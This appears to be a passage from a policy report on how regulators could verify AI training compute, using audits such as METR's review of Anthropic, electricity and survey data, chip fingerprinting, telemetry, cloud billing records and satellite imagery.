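KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, introduced on 7 December, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would be simpler to state than a cap, but inspectors would still have to distinguish the forbidden research from other work. Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a federal bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

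California also passed a law on certifying AI auditors in 2026, though SB 53 itself does not require independent audits. CalMatters' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), an opinion piece, describes Governor Newsom's order for audits of the most advanced systems and for a way to shut them down. Certification can help the state and the public judge whether an auditor is competent, but the findings will still depend on what a company lets the auditor see and publish.

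### What METR was allowed to see and publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much access an outside group can now get. Anthropic invited METR to study whether its AI development was speeding up. METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

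This was far more access than the Stanford team had when it scored companies on their public documents, or than outsiders have when they estimate training compute from prices and test scores. METR also has some financial independence. Chan and Huamani report that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

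Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but the redactions make it hard for other experts to test the conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain how to combine it.

An earlier review shows why access to the evidence matters. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reader who saw only the conclusion could not have found these problems.

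An auditor of compute allocation might face fewer redactions. A rival could learn little about how to build a better model from percentages for broad categories, and Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions only of projects outside capability research. The code and data behind each capability job are much more sensitive, so the public would probably never see the evidence for the largest category.

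METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied. An auditor with the same access could check whether a company had classified its logged jobs correctly, which is the first part of Lifland's task. To confirm that the log covered all the company's compute, the auditor would need evidence from other sources, such as records of its chips and electricity.

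## Electricity, chip and cloud records as a check

Electricity suppliers meter data centres to bill them, whether or not the companies inside publish anything about their models. An auditor checking whether a company's log is complete could therefore start with the meter, which the company does not usually control. But a meter reading gives only an upper limit on training compute.

### What 100 megawatts could compute

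Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) and has a PUE of 1.2, so about 83 MW reaches the computing equipment. An NVIDIA H100 takes about 1.4 kW, counting its share of the server and network. The site can then run roughly 60,000 chips:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 60,000 chips

If they all work for 90 days at 35% of their maximum 16-bit speed, they perform

60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

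That is enough for one model above California's threshold or about sixteen at the European one. The meter would record 216 GWh in either case, and it could record the same if the chips had spent the three months answering customers' questions. The result is therefore a ceiling on training compute, which the site reaches only if every chip trains the whole time. The ceiling also depends on the assumptions:

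| Assumption | Most the site could compute |
|---|---|
| H100 chips, 35% utilisation, 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same at 30% or 50% utilisation | 1.4 or 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same for a full year | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GB300 chips for 90 days, at 2 kW each and the speed NVIDIA reached with DeepSeek-V3's design | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

An electricity meter reading is of little use without a list of the chips in the building. An inspector who assumed H100s in a building full of GB300s would set the ceiling on computation at less than a third of its correct value.

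A ceiling on compute can still help a small company prove that it is small. A start-up whose only site draws 1 MW could not reach 10^25 FLOP on H100s even in a full year, and its electricity bills would be good evidence of that.

For the largest developers, the ceiling is too high to be useful. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. At 35% utilisation, these could perform 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 46 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, so almost any figure OpenAI gave for a new model would be consistent with the ceiling.

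The conversion between chip-hours and dollars looks sound. Epoch AI estimated a rate from press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily over the year from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, it spent about $1.74 per chip-hour, not far from the $2 that DeepSeek assumed.

Electricity use does not identify the user either. xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and later agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. The site could have used the same amount of electricity before and after. At Google, about half of all machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta's compute in mid-2025 was split about equally between advanced AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

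A grid operator with second-by-second power readings might recognise a large training run, which would not show in the annual totals that governments collect. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 describes how tens of thousands of GPUs could pause or resume together during training, changing the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Serving customers should not normally produce such abrupt swings, because their requests arrive independently.

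### What governments collect

Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required annual reports on data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators report total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water use, reused heat, renewable electricity, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. The form has no field for the electricity used for AI training.

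The first returns were due in September 2024, but the Commission's first technical report on the database, published in 2025, found that well under half of the eligible sites had filed. The public can see only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, because the Commission keeps each site's figures confidential.

The reporting rules do not require the Commission's energy department to share returns with the AI Office. The two could conceivably arrange this, as parts of the same institution, but the data would be hard to use. Energy figures are reported by model under the AI Act but by site in the database, and the model form has no field for where training took place. Many of the largest models are also trained in data centres outside the EU, which the database does not cover.

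On 27 November 2026, the United States proposed its own annual survey, covering every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, would run it and expects 1,400 responses a year, beginning in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer, but in an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said that it planned to develop a mandatory survey.

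The agency's pilot studies are the best guide to what it might ask. In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots and identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. Its letter to Warren lists topics including electricity use, on-site generation, building age and size, cooling, PUE and "server metrics". Server metrics could include the number of GPUs, but the letter does not mention AI training.

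A letter released by Senator Warren's office asked the agency to go further and compare the energy use of AI servers with that of general cloud computing. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for compulsory reports that separate training from inference (running finished models). It argues that poor data forces grid operators to plan too cautiously and raises costs for consumers. These reasons are unrelated to compute thresholds, but a separate figure for training would give AI regulators a much tighter upper bound on training compute than a site's total energy use would.

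The EIA plans to publish only aggregate results under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, so outsiders would probably never see the answers for a particular site. That law generally prevents an agency from using identifiable answers for anything except statistics without the respondent's consent. This protection is useful because companies are more likely to answer honestly if regulators can't use the answers against them.

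The Data Center Oversight Act, a bill that Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in Congress in late October, would make far more information public by having the EIA publish data centres' ownership, energy use and water use. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports that companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. The disclosures Edwards lists do not include AI training.

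Utilities may become a better source of electricity data than data centres. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). When the Senate passed the bill in November, Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, wrote that utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately. The Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, adds that the act requires the EIA to change Form 861, an existing survey, to cover computing sites. A utility's figures are independent of the AI developer, although its total may combine many customers.

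The same outlet reports that federal energy regulators have approved a register of customers that use at least 50 MW in the area served by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. A 50 MW site using H100s could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 112 days. The register would therefore list sites capable of reaching the threshold, though its purpose is to protect the grid. As chips become more efficient, smaller sites will also be able to reach it.

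### Chips that keep a record of training

Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that the chips themselves should hold evidence of what they had trained. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) His system would work roughly as follows:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and nobody can work back from it to the weights themselves.
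2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run produced each one. They repeat short stretches of that run to check that the record leads to the same weights.
4. Governments keep track of who owns the chips, so that inspectors know which ones to sample from.

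An inspector could learn much more from this than from a meter reading, including which chips trained a particular model, how much compute the training used and whether the run had followed a rule about data or methods.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips to find a large run. Suppose a run used 5% of the 60,000 chips in the earlier example, and each of those chips had saved at least one fingerprint from it. The chance of finding the run by checking 100 chips at random would be

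1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%.

Researchers have tested only parts of the system. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used small language models, including GPT-2, to test ways of checking a developer's account of its training data. Customers can already verify which built-in software an NVIDIA H100 is running, through a feature designed to protect confidential data, but the chip does not save fingerprints of the kind Shavit described. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would need a rule for how much difference to accept.

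The fourth step depends on governments more than on engineers. Inspectors could have a perfect record of every known chip and still miss the chips they don't know exist. A register of owners would need cooperation from manufacturers, resellers and other countries.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend combining several methods. They describe six largely independent approaches, which use security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think these could eventually let countries check each other's compliance, but caution that many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

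### Readings from working chips

Chip telemetry, the measurements a chip reports while it works, needs less new technology. NVIDIA's management software, which emissions trackers use to read power draw, also reports temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfers. Together, these readings can indicate what kind of job is running.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on such readings, taken once a second. The classifier had no access to the model's weights, training data or settings. When operators acted in good faith, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across different kinds of hardware.

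Even with accuracy that high, the classifier could raise many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier is equally accurate on training and other jobs. It would correctly flag about 98 training jobs and wrongly flag about 178 others, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by ignoring small jobs, since only runs on thousands of chips come near a legal threshold.

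An inspector who knew that a job was for training would still have to work out its FLOP count and decide which jobs belonged to the same model.

The larger problem is that the readings come from software on machines the operator runs, so outsiders still have to trust the company's own evidence. Rahman and Tajdari discuss remedies such as authenticated readings and monitoring software that starts up in a protected way. Another option is to measure a chip from outside, which Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) study in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off.

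Researchers need readings from large jobs whose purpose they know. Private developers have little reason to supply them, but operators of public supercomputers could. Switzerland's Alps machine, for example, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips and was used to train Apertus, an open model with published weights and training data. BLOOM's developers took similar readings on France's Jean Zay supercomputer when they measured its idle power.

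### Cloud companies' records

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already count the hours of use. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that these companies could keep records for regulators, check what customers say about their computing, help secure that computing and cut off customers who break the rules. They think that information the companies mostly hold already, such as the number of chips and how a customer uses them, could indicate how much compute a job uses and whether it is training or inference.

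Llama 3.1 shows how well billing records could work as a check. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for its largest model. If Meta had rented those H100s, the cloud company could have estimated from the bill that training took between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 30–50% utilisation. The true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. The whole estimated range is above the European threshold and below California's, so a regulator could have used it without seeing any of Meta's code, and would need to look more closely only at models near a threshold.

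Cloud companies have mature billing systems, so chip-hours are the most dependable figure they could report. It is less clear how well they could tell from the outside that a customer is training a model, or separate the final training run from the customer's experiments. They would also need a common format and a regulator entitled to receive the reports. Biden's 2023 executive order asked for rules of this kind, but they would have covered only foreign customers.

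Cloud records would cover some developers much better than others. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. When Google trains a Gemini model on its own machines, it is both the developer and the cloud company, so the records are no more independent than any other figure it publishes. Even Anthropic is not fully separate from its cloud providers, because Amazon and Google are also among its investors.

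### Satellite photographs and permits

Outsiders can learn about large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI studies satellite photographs, permits and company announcements, and estimates a site's power capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. Permits can also show the number and size of backup generators, or when a company plans to connect a new building.

This evidence is best for detecting sites and estimating how large they could become. It could alert an auditor to a building missing from a company's list. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Memphis data centres had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

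Photographs and permits show little else that a compute regulator needs. A finished building may be half empty while the company waits for chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. An analyst estimating a model's training compute from a building's size would need the same assumptions as for the ceiling, but would use an estimate of capacity instead of a meter reading.

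### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies can reasonably object that these records reveal commercial secrets. A rival who knew how many chips a developer had reserved, and for how long, could guess when the developer's next model would be ready. Publishing only aggregate figures, as the EIA plans to do, protects against this. Confidential reports to a regulator would too, if the regulator can keep them safe.

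Inspecting a training run is more intrusive because the inspector has to repeat part of it. Shavit proposes keeping the weights and data with the developer and running the check on computers that both sides trust. No one has yet worked out how to build such a facility for countries that suspect each other of spying. Probes outside the chip could also expose secrets, since researchers have used electromagnetic signals to work out a model's design. Ordinary telemetry exposes less but is easier to doubt.

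The privacy objection is strongest for cloud companies, because their customers include hospitals, banks and newspapers, few of which would want a provider to inspect their work for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can use information they already need for billing, without reading customers' data. A high threshold would also exclude most customers, because few businesses spend millions of dollars renting chips for one project.

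Baker and colleagues raise the wider concern that a system able to monitor the world's AI chips could help a government abuse its power. They want safeguards built in from the start. This seems better than a promise to use the system responsibly, which a later government might not keep.

The US Energy Information Administration expects its data-centre survey to take 12,200 hours a year in total and cost about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per data centre. Adding a question about AI training would cost little more if operators knew the answer. Operators that rent space or machines to others often don't, so their customers would have to supply it.

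Changing the chips would take longer and cost more, and the millions already in use might never gain the new features. But growth would quickly reduce the older chips' share of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year and every new chip could record the training done on it, those chips would provide two thirds of the total after one year and almost nine tenths after two. The older chips would still provide about as much computing power as the whole world had when the change began, and inspectors would need other evidence to account for it.
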